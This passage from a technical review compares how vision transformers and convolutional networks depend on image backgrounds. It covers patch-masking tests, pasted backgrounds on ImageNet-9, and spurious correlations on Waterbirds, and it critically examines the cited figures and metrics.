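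DeiT had a much lower RFS than ViT. The two share an architecture, so attention can't be the cause of this difference. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that DeiT's heavy augmentation made it more sensitive to backgrounds. CutMix could have this effect, even though it places parts of objects in unrelated scenes, because it assigns labels by area. If it pastes a rectangle of bare grass from a cow photograph over a quarter of a ship photograph, the target becomes 25% "cow" and 75% "ship". The network can then reduce its training error by treating grass as evidence for "cow". Random erasing can have a similar effect when it covers most of the cow and leaves the label unchanged.

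However, the comparison does not isolate augmentation, because the ViTs were also pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The difference in augmentation may also be smaller than the names suggest. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained no ViT below the base size, so the tiny and small ViTs on RIVAL10 must come from a later recipe, possibly AugReg, which also uses strong augmentation. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train one architecture with both recipes on both datasets.

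The training method also changed RFS within other architectures. Adversarial training lowered RFS in ResNets, and by about the same amount when the permitted change to each training image was tripled. Contrastive training, which teaches a network to give matching inputs similar representations, lowered RFS in both ResNets and ViTs. SimCLR, which matches two altered views of one image, had the second-lowest RFS, after the adversarially trained ResNets.

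When Moayeri and colleagues replaced 16-pixel patches with 32-pixel ones in small and base-size ViTs, average RFS fell. A 32-pixel patch covers four times the area, so it more often includes both object and background. Noise on the background then also damages tokens that carry information about the object. This may explain the fall, but Moayeri and colleagues did not test it.

The results also depended on the object's class. In several kinds of network, noise on the background of ship images often did more harm than noise on the ship itself. Transformers varied less between classes, and ViT was relatively sensitive to the object in every class.

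### Grey backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues then replaced the background with uniform mid-grey. Transformers did well on these images without further training, while SimCLR and the adversarially trained ResNets lost the most accuracy. Such a loss could mean that a network relied on the background. It could also mean that the network's features still identify the object but the linear layer, trained on ordinary images, misclassifies them.

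To distinguish these cases, Moayeri and colleagues trained a new linear layer for each network on images with grey backgrounds. If the features still identified the object, but in an altered form, the new layer could learn to use them. Only the layers trained on transformer features classified the images without losing accuracy. In the other networks, the grey background had apparently disturbed the object's features, even though the object's pixels had not changed. They conclude that a change in one region affects the processing of other regions much less in transformers than in ResNets.

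These transformers included DeiT, so the advantage doesn't require pretraining on ImageNet-21k. It could still depend on augmentation, because none of the convolutional networks in the study used DeiT's training recipe. The result also makes masking experiments harder to interpret. A ResNet that fails to recognize a cow against plain grey may do so because the grey interferes with its features for "cow", rather than because it relied on grass.

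### Removing patches

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) divided ImageNet validation images into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels and set some of the squares to zero. With a random half of each image missing, DeiT-S had an accuracy of 70%, while ResNet-50, which has about the same number of parameters, had 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. With 90% of each image missing, DeiT-B classified 37% of the images correctly.

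Naseer and colleagues also compared each network's final features for whole and masked images. With a quarter of the image missing, the correlation was 0.32 for ResNet-50 and 0.90 for DeiT-B. With half missing, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.77. They attribute the difference to attention. In DeiT-B, attention covers the whole image in the early layers and concentrates on the remaining patches in the later layers.

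Random removal affects both objects and backgrounds. To remove patches more selectively, Naseer and colleagues used DINO, a ViT trained without labels whose attention tends to focus on the main object. They removed either the patches with the most attention (salient) or those with the least (non-salient). The transformers withstood both kinds of removal better than ResNet-50. DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.7% on whole images to about 70% with either kind of removal at the 50% level.

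The similar losses don't mean that DeiT-B relies equally on object and background. The percentages are shares of DINO's attention, and half of that attention may fall on a tenth of the pixels, so the two masks can cover very different areas. DINO is also a transformer, so other transformers may give little attention to the same patches it does, in which case removing the "background" would harm them less than a ResNet.

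Augmentation could have prepared DeiT for this test, since random erasing and CutMix hid parts of its training images. Naseer and colleagues list their ResNet-50 as trained without this kind of augmentation. However, DeiT was not trained on the exact task, because erasing one rectangle differs from removing about a hundred scattered squares.

In another experiment, they trained small DeiTs without the usual augmentation on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which painting styles replace the original textures. These networks still handled missing patches better than a ResNet-50 trained on the same images. Since neither was trained on images with erased regions, some of the advantage probably comes from the transformer design rather than from augmentation.

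### Why blank pixels can disrupt a convolutional network

In another test, the same team kept the object and its whole background but shrank each image to 128 × 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black square 224 pixels wide. The images lost some fine detail, and black filled 67% of the input. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these images correctly, compared with 5.4% for ResNet-50. Smaller objects and lower resolution probably account for some of the lost accuracy, but ResNet-50 can clearly fail on a mostly black input even when the scene is complete.

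Black is an extreme input for most of these networks. Preprocessing usually subtracts the average ImageNet colour from each pixel and divides by the standard deviation, so mid-grey becomes roughly 0 and black roughly −2. A convolutional filter multiplies these values by its fixed weights and sums the results, so a black region can produce strong responses. The border between a black square and the picture also forms a sharp, straight edge that isn't in the original scene.

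Convolution then spreads these responses. After the first group of blocks in ResNet-50, each unit has a receptive field 35 pixels wide, which overlaps at least three 16-pixel squares in each direction, or nine in total. If half the squares are black, the chance that a given receptive field contains no black pixels is at most about (1/2)⁹, or 0.2%. Almost every unit at that depth has therefore processed some black pixels.

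A ViT with 16-pixel patches has an advantage if the removed squares line up with its patches. Half of its tokens then contain only black, and the other half contain only picture. Attention can give the black tokens small weights, which limits their influence on the others. Content-dependent weights are therefore useful for handling blanks, but this doesn't establish that the ViT would depend less on an ordinary background of sand or grass.

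### ConvNeXt and Swin with missing patches

If fixed filters were the main problem, ConvNeXt should fail as badly as ResNet-50. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues tested both in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024). They mainly studied a newer kind of network that scans an image patch by patch, and used ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin for comparison. The tests used 5,000 ImageNet validation images that were easy for these networks. All the networks in the table below were 96% to 98% accurate on the unmasked images.

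The first four columns give accuracy after the random removal of half the image, in squares of different sizes. Malik and colleagues label their results "10% to 90%" but print ten rows. The first row is almost identical for every size of square and evidently shows unmasked images, so the sixth row should be 50%. The last two columns give accuracy after removal of the patches with the most DINO attention.

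| Network | Half removed, 16-pixel squares | Half removed, 8-pixel squares | Half removed, 4-pixel squares | Half removed, single pixels | 50% of salient content removed | 90% of salient content removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.43 | 0.56 | 1.46 | 11.85 | 44.78 | 2.14 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.07 | 23.89 | 5.17 | 26.13 | 88.22 | 33.80 |
| ViT-S | 85.10 | 25.91 | 8.96 | 23.24 | 85.26 | 24.26 |
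| Swin-T | 91.05 | 85.40 | 41.57 | 18.84 | 90.24 | 46.42 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.76 | 58.05 | 34.97 | 47.28 | 92.60 | 46.52 |
| ViT-B | 89.21 | 39.97 | 15.24 | 43.27 | 85.34 | 24.72 |
| Swin-B | 93.25 | 88.36 | 69.11 | 31.09 | 92.98 | 51.80 |

With 16-pixel squares, ConvNeXt-T scored 70% and ResNet-50 only 2%, although both are convolutional and similar in size. ConvNeXt-B matched ViT-B, even though ViT-B was pretrained on ImageNet-21k. ResNet-50's low score is therefore not typical of convolutional networks. ConvNeXt probably did better partly because it was trained with CutMix and random erasing, but its architecture also differs from ResNet-50's in several ways.

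The size of the squares changed the ranking. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 89% with 16-pixel squares to 40% with 8-pixel squares, although the missing area was the same. Each of its patches contains four 8-pixel squares, so the chance that a patch stays intact is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. A ViT can ignore a token that is entirely black, but not the black quarter of a token that also contains part of the cow. Swin's patches are 4 pixels wide, so 8-pixel squares still remove whole tokens, and Swin-B still scored 88%. Removing single pixels damages almost every patch in either design. When Malik and colleagues did this, Swin-B dropped to 31% and ConvNeXt-B did best.

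Swin and ConvNeXt are the closest to a matched comparison here, yet with 8-pixel squares, Swin-B scored 30 points higher than ConvNeXt-B, and Swin-T scored 62 points higher than ConvNeXt-T. Pretraining data and augmentation don't obviously explain differences this large. A more obvious explanation is that attention can give blank tokens little weight, which is also consistent with Swin losing its advantage when no clean tokens remain.

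Another test by Malik and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They removed pixels from each square of the image, increasing the share removed from one side of the image to the other, which left many patches partly damaged. ConvNeXt handled this better than ViT and Swin.

Removing salient patches tests background reliance more directly. When Malik and colleagues removed 90% of the salient content, what remained was probably mostly background, with some parts of the object. ConvNeXt-B scored 47% on these images and ViT-B 25%. Among the smaller models, ConvNeXt-T scored 34% and ViT-S 24%. In the bounding-box test by Ghiasi and colleagues, however, every ViT had scored higher on backgrounds than every convolutional network. The two tests use different masks and images, but the reversal suggests that the bounding-box result depended on the choice of convolutional networks, all of which predate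 the vision transformer.

Testing a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, like the one Liu, Mao and colleagues developed into ConvNeXt, would help explain why ConvNeXt handles missing patches better than ResNet-50. If the retrained network handled them about as well as ConvNeXt does, the training recipe would account for most of ResNet-50's failures under masking. If it still failed, the cause would more likely be the later changes to the architecture, such as the 4-pixel patches and wider filters.

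## What happens when the object is pasted onto another background?

Hiding the background leaves a blank region, which can itself disrupt a network. Pasting the object onto another photograph avoids this problem and is closer to ordinary use, where a cow may stand on a beach. ImageNet-9 includes such pictures for nine broad classes. In a 2021 comparison, a transformer did better on one measure and a convolutional network on another. In 2025 results for networks trained with modern recipes, the two designs scored almost the same.

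### ViT and BiT on ImageNet-9

Paul and Chen compared ViT-L/16 with BiT-M R101x3, a convolutional network with 101 layers, each three times the normal width, and included ResNet-50 as a baseline. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent on the original photographs, on backgrounds from the object's own class (Mixed-Same) and on random backgrounds (Mixed-Rand). Three other figures follow from these: the drop from Original to Mixed-Same, the BG-Gap (Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand), and the increase in errors from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand.

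| Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Drop from Original to Mixed-Same | BG-Gap | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 96.67 | 88.49 | 81.68 | 8.18 | 6.81 | 59% |
| BiT-M R101x3 | 94.32 | 81.19 | 76.62 | 13.13 | 4.57 | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.6 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 53% |

The ranking depends on the measure. ViT has the highest accuracy on random backgrounds, while BiT has the smallest BG-Gap. ResNet-50 has the largest BG-Gap, but ViT's error rate rises by the largest proportion, from 11.51% to 18.32%.

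ViT is 5.06 points more accurate than BiT on random backgrounds. Paul and Chen conclude from these figures that ViT is more robust to backgrounds, which is true if robustness means accuracy on random backgrounds. But ViT leads by 7.30 points when the background fits the class. Its lead shrinks when the background stops fitting, so lower dependence on the background can't be the source of the lead. BiT is more robust by BG-Gap, which Paul and Chen describe as a measure of how much background correlations matter when the correct object is present.

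ViT's BG-Gap is modestly larger than BiT's. ImageNet-9 has 4,050 test images, and ViT gets 276 fewer right on Mixed-Rand than on Mixed-Same, compared with 185 fewer for BiT. If all four accuracies varied independently, the difference of 2.24 points between the gaps would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both networks classify the same objects. The gaps for ViT and ResNet-50 differ by only 0.49 points, too little to interpret.

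A two-point difference in BG-Gap between one transformer and one convolutional network is weak evidence about the two designs in general, because convolutional networks differ among themselves by more than that. When Xiao and colleagues tested several of them in 2020, EfficientNet-B0's BG-Gap was almost six points larger than ResNet-50's, although their ImageNet accuracies were almost equal (77.2% and 77.6%).

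### How well matched are the networks?

ViT-L/16 and this BiT appear well matched for comparison. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, where their published accuracies are 85.15% and 84.7%. BiT has 388 million parameters and ViT has 305 million. Neither the larger pretraining set nor published accuracy can explain a difference between them.

However, BiT may have performed below its usual level in these tests. Paul and Chen ran both networks on 1,000 unaltered images from the ImageNet validation set as the baseline for a masking experiment. ViT scored 83%, about two points below its published accuracy. BiT scored 79%, 5.7 points below its published accuracy, a gap of about five standard errors for a sample of that size. BiT also did worse than ResNet-50 on the original ImageNet-9 photographs, even though its published ImageNet accuracy is almost nine points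 higher than the 76% that Paul and Chen list for their ResNet baseline.

A difference in preprocessing, such as a smaller image size, could explain both results. It could also have made the pasted images harder for BiT to classify. If so, part of ViT's lead on Mixed-Rand comes from that difference.

The ResNet-50 figures have a different weakness, which is that Paul and Chen took them from earlier reports and did not run the network themselves. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues reported that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on Original, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. That Mixed-Same score is 3.9 points lower than the table's, perhaps because the weights or the version of the test set differed. ResNet-50 has a larger BG-Gap than ViT with the table's figures, but a smaller one with the 2020 figures.

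### How much accuracy does pasting itself cost?

ViT classifies 331 fewer images correctly on Mixed-Same than on Original, and BiT classifies 532 fewer. The new background still comes from the right class, so flaws in the pasted pictures probably cause much of this drop. The cut-outs have rough edges, and the backgrounds come from Only-BG-T, in which repeated strips of scenery fill the bounding box of the removed object. If the pasted object is smaller than that box, some of the strips remain visible around it.

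Flaws in the pasting don't explain the whole drop. The class "bird" combines 52 ImageNet classes, so a seabird in a forest still counts as Mixed-Same if the forest came from another bird photograph. A network that needs the sea to recognise a seabird will fail on this picture. This failure comes from background dependence, but it lowers the Mixed-Same score and so makes the BG-Gap smaller.

A network's tolerance of pasting can also distort its BG-Gap, because a random background can't cause a new error on an image that the network already misclassifies because of pasting. BiT gets 296 fewer Mixed-Same images right than ViT. If BiT tolerated pasting as well as ViT and got these 296 images right, but then failed on 91 of them when the backgrounds were random, the two BG-Gaps would be equal. BiT's gap may therefore be small only because BiT already misclassified the objects most affected by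 the background.

Xiao and colleagues' results include a clear example of this problem in a single architecture, ResNet-50. They compared the model trained on all of ImageNet with one trained only on the nine broad classes.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| All suitable ImageNet images, nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |

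Both networks lose about 20 points of accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand. The network trained on 1,000 classes loses most of that when the object is pasted onto another background of the same class, while the nine-class network loses most of it when the background's class changes. Although the two networks have the same architecture, their BG-Gaps differ by 8.3 points, almost four times the difference between ViT and BiT.

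One possible reason is that 630 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels lie outside the nine groups, which gives the first network many more possible wrong answers for a strange-looking picture. Xiao and colleagues tested a related idea by training networks on the same images with between nine and 144 classes. Using more classes reduced the BG-Gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Adding training images had no noticeable effect on the gap. Xiao and colleagues did not explain the difference between the two ResNets.

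Training a convolutional network on images that break the link between object and scene can also make it almost independent of the background. When Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand pictures, it scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand. A ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs scored 73.8% and 53.6%. Between Original and Mixed-Same, the network trained on Mixed-Rand lost 1.9 points, compared with 12.2 for the other. However, its accuracy on original photographs was lower, at 73.2% instead of 86.0%.

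### Could attention make a network more tolerant of pasting?

A ViT may handle rough edges better than a convolutional network. Suppose someone pastes a square object 96 pixels wide into a picture. Units in ResNet-50 have 35-pixel receptive fields after the first group of blocks, so only those in the central 62 × 62 pixels, or 42% of the object's area, receive input only from the object. The other units over the object already combine parts of it with the cut edge or the new background.

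In a ViT with 16-pixel patches, at least 25 patches fit entirely inside the same object, and they cover 69% of its area. Before the first attention step, their tokens are computed only from object pixels. Attention can then give small weights to tokens from patches on the object's edge, much as it can with blank patches.

ViT's smaller loss on Mixed-Same fits this account. We would expect BiT to do worse for the same reason as ResNet-50, since the two share a basic design. But the drop also depends on training, and the doubts about BiT's performance apply here too. In Paul and Chen's table, ResNet-50 lost only 1.2 points more than ViT, despite a smaller pretraining set and about a twelfth of the parameters. Testing the account requires networks with more similar training, and the results from 2025 come closer to that.

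### Challenge accuracy and the worst backgrounds

Paul and Chen also report a "challenge accuracy" on ImageNet-9. ResNet-50 scored 22.3%, ViT-L/16 scored 20.02% and BiT scored 3.78%. Their order is reversed for BG-Gap, the average accuracy loss from random backgrounds, where BiT has the smallest loss and ResNet-50 the largest.

Paul and Chen describe challenge accuracy as showing how well a network can detect whether an image's foreground is vulnerable, and refer to a public challenge built on ImageNet-9 for the details. The score is most likely the percentage of objects that a network classifies correctly on every background in the test. This interpretation is based on an experiment by Xiao and colleagues, who searched for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background caused the network to answer with the background's class. No background did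 so for the remaining 12.5%, and challenge accuracy is probably a share of this kind.

If this reading is right, small differences in average accuracy can become large differences in challenge accuracy. Suppose a network has a 1% chance of failing on a given object for each background, independently of the others. The chance that it succeeds on all 100 backgrounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. If the chance of failure is 3%, the chance of success on all 100 falls to about 5%. A network that is slightly worse at handling pasted pictures would then do much worse on the challenge, even if it didn't use the background at all. This could explain BiT's score, since BiT already misses 19% of objects on backgrounds from the right class.

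In practice the failures aren't independent, because some backgrounds are much more harmful than others. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, a single insect background could cause a ResNet-50 to classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects. All the insect backgrounds together could do so for 67%. Challenge accuracy therefore depends heavily on a few extreme backgrounds, whereas BG-Gap reflects the effect of a typical change of background.

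Paul and Chen were surprised that ViT scored below ResNet-50. They suspect that cutting the image into small patches limits ViT's ability to process local structure. This does not explain why BiT, which doesn't cut images into patches this way, scored far lower than both. The ResNet-50 score also comes from an earlier report, so the 2.3-point difference between it and ViT may have other causes.

Paul and Chen treat ViT's higher score than BiT's on the challenge as further evidence of background robustness. The result suggests that ViT can recognise more objects regardless of background. But it can't establish that ViT relies less on the background, because BiT would also score lower if it had more trouble with pasted objects in general.

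### Results from 2025

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* gives ImageNet-9 results for newer networks, four of which are shown in the table. Its ResNets and standard ViTs were trained only on ImageNet-1k, with labels and modern training recipes. It also tests DINOv2, a family of ViTs pretrained on images without labels. The BG-Gap for the standard ViT-B differs by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded accuracies.

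| Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet-1k | 97.3 | 92.1 | 87.4 | 4.7 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-1k | 97.9 | 92.4 | 87.9 | 4.6 |
| ViT-B, DINOv2 | 98.1 | 93.1 | 87.1 | 6.0 |
| ViT-L, DINOv2 | 98.3 | 95.5 | 90.2 | 5.3 |

ResNet-152 and the standard ViT-B have almost the same BG-Gap, and their accuracy falls by similar amounts from Original to Mixed-Same, 5.2 and 5.5 points respectively. If attention made a network much more tolerant of pasting, ViT-B should have lost clearly less, but neither design shows a clear advantage. Their training recipes aren't identical, but both networks used the same labelled images and have similar accuracies, so this is a fairer test of the two designs than the 2021 comparison with ResNet-50.

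The two ViT-B networks, by contrast, differ by 1.4 points in BG-Gap. DINOv2 does slightly better than the standard ViT-B when the background fits the class and slightly worse when it doesn't. They share the same basic architecture, so the difference probably comes from training. The paper describes it as surprising that DINOv2 has a larger BG-Gap than standard convolutional networks and ViTs, and concludes that pretraining does not inherently improve robustness to backgrounds. The comparison can't separate the effect of DINOv2's pretraining images from that of learning without labels, because DINOv2 differs from the standard ViT-B in both.

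The conclusion also depends on using BG-Gap. On Mixed-Rand, the large DINOv2 network scores 90.2%, compared with 89.4% for a standard ViT-L and 87.4% for ResNet-152. Someone choosing a network for pictures with unfamiliar backgrounds might reasonably prefer DINOv2, despite its larger gap. As with ViT and BiT in 2021, the network that is more accurate on new backgrounds also gains more when the background fits the object.

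In 2020, Xiao and colleagues found that convolutional networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at classifying images from the background alone, but also tended to have smaller BG-Gaps. DINOv2 does not fit the second part of this pattern, because it has both the highest accuracy on original photographs and the largest gaps of the four networks in the table.

The newer results suggest that training recipes matter a good deal for convolutional networks. With a modern recipe, ResNet-50 scores 84.6% on Mixed-Rand, compared with 78.9% in Paul and Chen's table and 76.3% in Xiao and colleagues' results. Its accuracy on original photographs is 96.4%, barely higher than before. It also does better on random backgrounds than the 2021 ViT-L/16, which had a larger pretraining set and scored 81.68%.

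CutMix, which is common in modern training recipes, may contribute to this improvement because it trains a network on many pictures with artificial borders. Some of the improvement may also come from differences between the papers' test procedures, since two published sets of figures for the older ResNet-50 differ by up to 3.9 points.

Changing the design of a ViT can reduce the gap further. The paper's own network, a ViT that selects the object's patches and bases its answer only on those, has a BG-Gap of 2.4 points. It scores 91.1% on Mixed-Rand, more than any network in the table. It also starts from DINOv2 weights, so the larger gaps of the ordinary DINOv2 networks aren't an unavoidable result of attention or of this pretraining.

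### Comparing the same object on two backgrounds

BG-Gap compares overall accuracies, but the mixed versions of ImageNet-9 also allow a comparison object by object. Wang and Lu (2026) pair each Mixed-Same picture with the Mixed-Rand picture that shows the same object at the same size and in the same place. They use these pairs as a supplementary test of how a background's influence changes from layer to layer. Their main comparison of ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16 uses other datasets.

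They also repeat the ImageNet-9 test with Only-FG, where the object has no natural background. A result that appears with both replacements is less likely to depend on one new scene. Comparing the two also helps check for effects of pasting, since they don't share all their flaws.

Wang and Lu keep a pair only if removing the fitting background lowers the network's pre-softmax score for its original answer by at least 0.5. The filter suits their purpose, because they can trace a background's influence only where it has one. But which pairs they keep depends on the network, so the results for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 may describe different objects. A network that rarely used the background would leave few pairs, but could still appear strongly dependent on it in those few.

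## Which networks learn a misleading background during fine-tuning?

ImageNet-9 measures how much networks rely on links between objects and scenes learned from ordinary photographs. Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, measures how easily a network learns a new link during fine-tuning. Nearly all its training images pair a bird with a matching background, but half its test images don't. In 2022, ViTs did better than BiT networks on Waterbirds, though only after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. Later results suggest that much of the difference came from training methods.

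### How Waterbirds works

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds in 2020 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water from Places, a collection of scenes. A network has to label each bird as a landbird or a waterbird.

| Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 |
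| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 5,794 test images, and *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) reports that half of them, 2,897, have a mismatched background. A network that used only the background would therefore classify 95% of the training images correctly, 50% of the test images, and none of the waterbirds on land.

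A network can fit the 240 Waterbirds training images with misleading backgrounds by learning what waterbirds look like or by memorising the images, but only the first helps it classify new images. When Ghosal and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 and BiT-R50x3 on Waterbirds without pretraining, both fitted every training image but had a worst-group accuracy of about 0.1% on the test set. Neither design learned to recognise the birds from so few images, so nearly all useful comparisons start from pretrained networks.

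Average accuracy on this dataset can be a plain average over the test images, or it can weight each group by its share of the training set. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) uses the weighted average, which is common practice. Mismatched images then count for only 5% of the average, so a network that used only the background would score 95%. The averages below are probably plain averages, because several are too low to be explained by errors on images that carry only 5% of the weight.

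### ViT and BiT

Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds without any method to counter the misleading backgrounds. The table gives the results from their 2022 preprint, in percent.

| Network | Pretraining | Parameters (millions) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 86.1 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 93.9 |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet-21k | 21.8 | 96.3 | 85.5 | 93.3 |
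| ViT-Ti/16 | ImageNet-21k | 5.6 | 89.5 | 71.7 | 77.6 |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | ImageNet-21k | 211 | 94.9 | 80.5 | 92.9 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | ImageNet-21k | 23.5 | 92.1 | 75.1 | 88.9 |
| DeiT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 86.1 | 85.9 | 44.6 | 71.9 |
| DeiT-S/16 | ImageNet-1k | 21.8 | 84.5 | 46.7 | 74.3 |
| BiT-S-R50x3 | ImageNet-1k | 211 | 87.0 | 60.3 | 77.8 |
| BiT-S-R50x1 | ImageNet-1k | 23.5 | 86.3 | 63.5 | 78.7 |

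With ImageNet-21k pretraining, ViT-B/16 beats the much larger BiT-M-R50x3 by 8.8 points in worst-group accuracy. If the test set has the same mix of groups as the validation set, it contains about 640 waterbirds on land, and ViT-B/16 classifies about 56 more of them correctly. The difference is much larger than the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of 1.95 points for the ViT and 1.02 for BiT.

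With ImageNet-1k pretraining, the order reverses. The transformer DeiT-B trails the convolutional BiT-S-R50x3 by 15.7 points in worst-group accuracy, although their average accuracies differ by only 1.1 points. DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B/16 but half its worst-group accuracy, so attention by itself doesn't prevent a network from learning the misleading background.

Every ImageNet-21k network except ViT-Ti classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. BiT therefore failed even though it could fit these exceptions, because what it learned from them carried over less well to new birds.

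### Why the consistency scores are so close

Consistency is the share of correctly classified birds that keep the same predicted label when the background changes. ViT-B/16 scores 93.9%, only one point above BiT-M-R50x3 at 92.9%. Ghosal and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between runs, so a one-point difference is weak evidence that either network depends less on the background.

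The one-point lead is compatible with the 8.8-point lead in worst-group accuracy, because consistency is measured over both kinds of bird. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images. If they also make up 23% of the test pairs, and the networks differ only on waterbirds, an 8.8-point difference on waterbirds becomes a difference of about 2 points in consistency across all pairs.

The expected difference may be even smaller, because the pairs probably include the birds that the networks trained on. There are 11,788 pairs, exactly the number of images in the training, validation and test sets combined. If both networks do equally well on the training birds, the expected difference falls to about 1.2 points.

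This estimate is rough and doesn't fit the smaller networks. ViT-S/16 leads BiT-M-R50x1 by 4.4 points in consistency, more than the same reasoning predicts. Also, a waterbird that BiT can't recognise on any background lowers its worst-group accuracy but may never enter its consistency score.

Ghosal and colleagues also showed the networks land and water scenes with no bird in them, and checked whether a score calculated from each network's outputs separated these scenes from bird pictures. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that the score ranks a random bird picture above a random empty scene. Guessing gives 50%. ViT-B/16 reached 91.0% and BiT-M-R50x3 only 59.0%. BiT's outputs were apparently almost the same with and without a bird, as we would expect from a network that treats the scene as enough evidence for a label. But the score depends on the size of the outputs, which can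 vary with the learning rate and the length of training.

### Differences in training

The networks differed in learning rate and length of training. ViT-B/16 had 2,000 fine-tuning steps, ViT-S/16 had 1,000 and the BiT networks had 500, all with 512 images per step. That is about 214, 107 and 53 passes through the training set. The transformers' initial learning rate was ten times BiT's.

Longer training can improve accuracy on the rare groups. ViT-S/16's average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 passes, but its accuracy on mismatched images improved until about the 50th. BiT's training ended near that point, at a much lower learning rate. BiT had fitted the training images by then, but Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether training it longer would have improved its worst-group accuracy.

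The networks also differed in their pretraining recipes. BiT's augmentation was much weaker than DeiT's, and probably weaker than that of the smaller ViTs. Although DeiT-B and BiT-S share a pretraining set, either the recipe or the architecture could explain the 15.7-point difference.

### The journal version

The preprint concludes that ViTs are more robust to spurious correlations than convolutional networks when the pretraining set is large enough, and less robust when it is small. The 2023 journal version drops this comparison from its abstract and states instead that larger transformers and more pretraining data improve robustness. It finds limited robustness in both types of network with ImageNet-1k pretraining.

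Ghosal and colleagues also replaced DeiT with DeiT-III, which uses a later training recipe for almost the same architecture, and added Swin and ConvNeXt. The BiT results stayed the same.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-21k: average | ImageNet-21k: worst group | ImageNet-1k: average | ImageNet-1k: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-B | 85.8 | 95.7 | 82.5 | 91.6 | 69.6 |
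| DeiT-III-S | 21.8 | 93.6 | 76.2 | 90.6 | 65.1 |
| Swin-B | 86.7 | 95.7 | 87.5 | 92.3 | 61.7 |
| Swin-T | 27.5 | 93.9 | 78.5 | 91.3 | 50.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.5 | 93.1 | 76.7 | 87.3 | 66.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 27.9 | 90.3 | 69.6 | 85.1 | 63.2 |

DeiT-III-B has a worst-group accuracy of 69.6% with ImageNet-1k pretraining, compared with 44.6% for DeiT-B in the preprint. The 25-point improvement most likely comes from a different training recipe, and it puts the transformer ahead of BiT-S. The preprint's reversal therefore depended on the choice of DeiT.

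The training recipe may also explain much of ViT's lead with ImageNet-21k pretraining. ViT-S/16 scored 85.5%, but DeiT-III-S, which has the same size and pretraining set, scored 76.2%, only 1.1 points above the convolutional BiT-M-R50x1 (23.5 million parameters). Since two transformers of this size with different recipes differ by 9.3 points, ViT-S/16's lead of about 10 points over BiT-M-R50x1 can't be credited to attention.

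Swin and ConvNeXt are the closest match in size and training recipe, and which one does better depends on the pretraining set. Swin-B beats ConvNeXt-B by 10.8 points when both are pretrained on ImageNet-21k but trails it by 4.4 with ImageNet-1k. The tiny versions show the same reversal. A large pretraining set might therefore help attention more than convolution. However, the implementation details omit ConvNeXt's learning rate, so its fine-tuning settings may have been less suitable than Swin's.

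The reversal with ImageNet-1k also appears only in worst-group accuracy. Swin-B has lower worst-group accuracy than ConvNeXt-B but higher average accuracy, 92.3% against 87.3%. If the worst group is waterbirds on land and makes up 11% of the test set, it accounts for about 4 points of error in each network. The other three groups add 3.5 points for Swin-B and 8.9 for ConvNeXt-B. Many of these errors probably come from landbirds on water, the other mismatched group. ConvNeXt-B may therefore have made more background errors in total, spread over both mismatched groups.

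### Fewer exceptions and stronger augmentation

The journal version also tests smaller training sets with the same proportions. The set at a tenth of the original size has 480 images, including only five of waterbirds on land. With this set, DeiT-III-B's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.5% to 60.6%, and BiT-M-R50x3's fell from 80.5% to 52.2%. The transformer's lead grew from 2.0 to 8.4 points, which suggests that it learns more from a few birds on atypical backgrounds. Among the smallest networks, DeiT-III-S led BiT-M-R50x1 by 5.6 points on this set.

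Augmentation during fine-tuning had much larger effects, at least on BiT. CutMix reduced worst-group accuracy from 75.1% to 40.8% for BiT-M-R50x1 and from 63.6% to 20.7% for the ImageNet-1k version, BiT-S-R50x1. Birds fill only a small part of these pictures, so CutMix often rewards a network for linking water with waterbirds.

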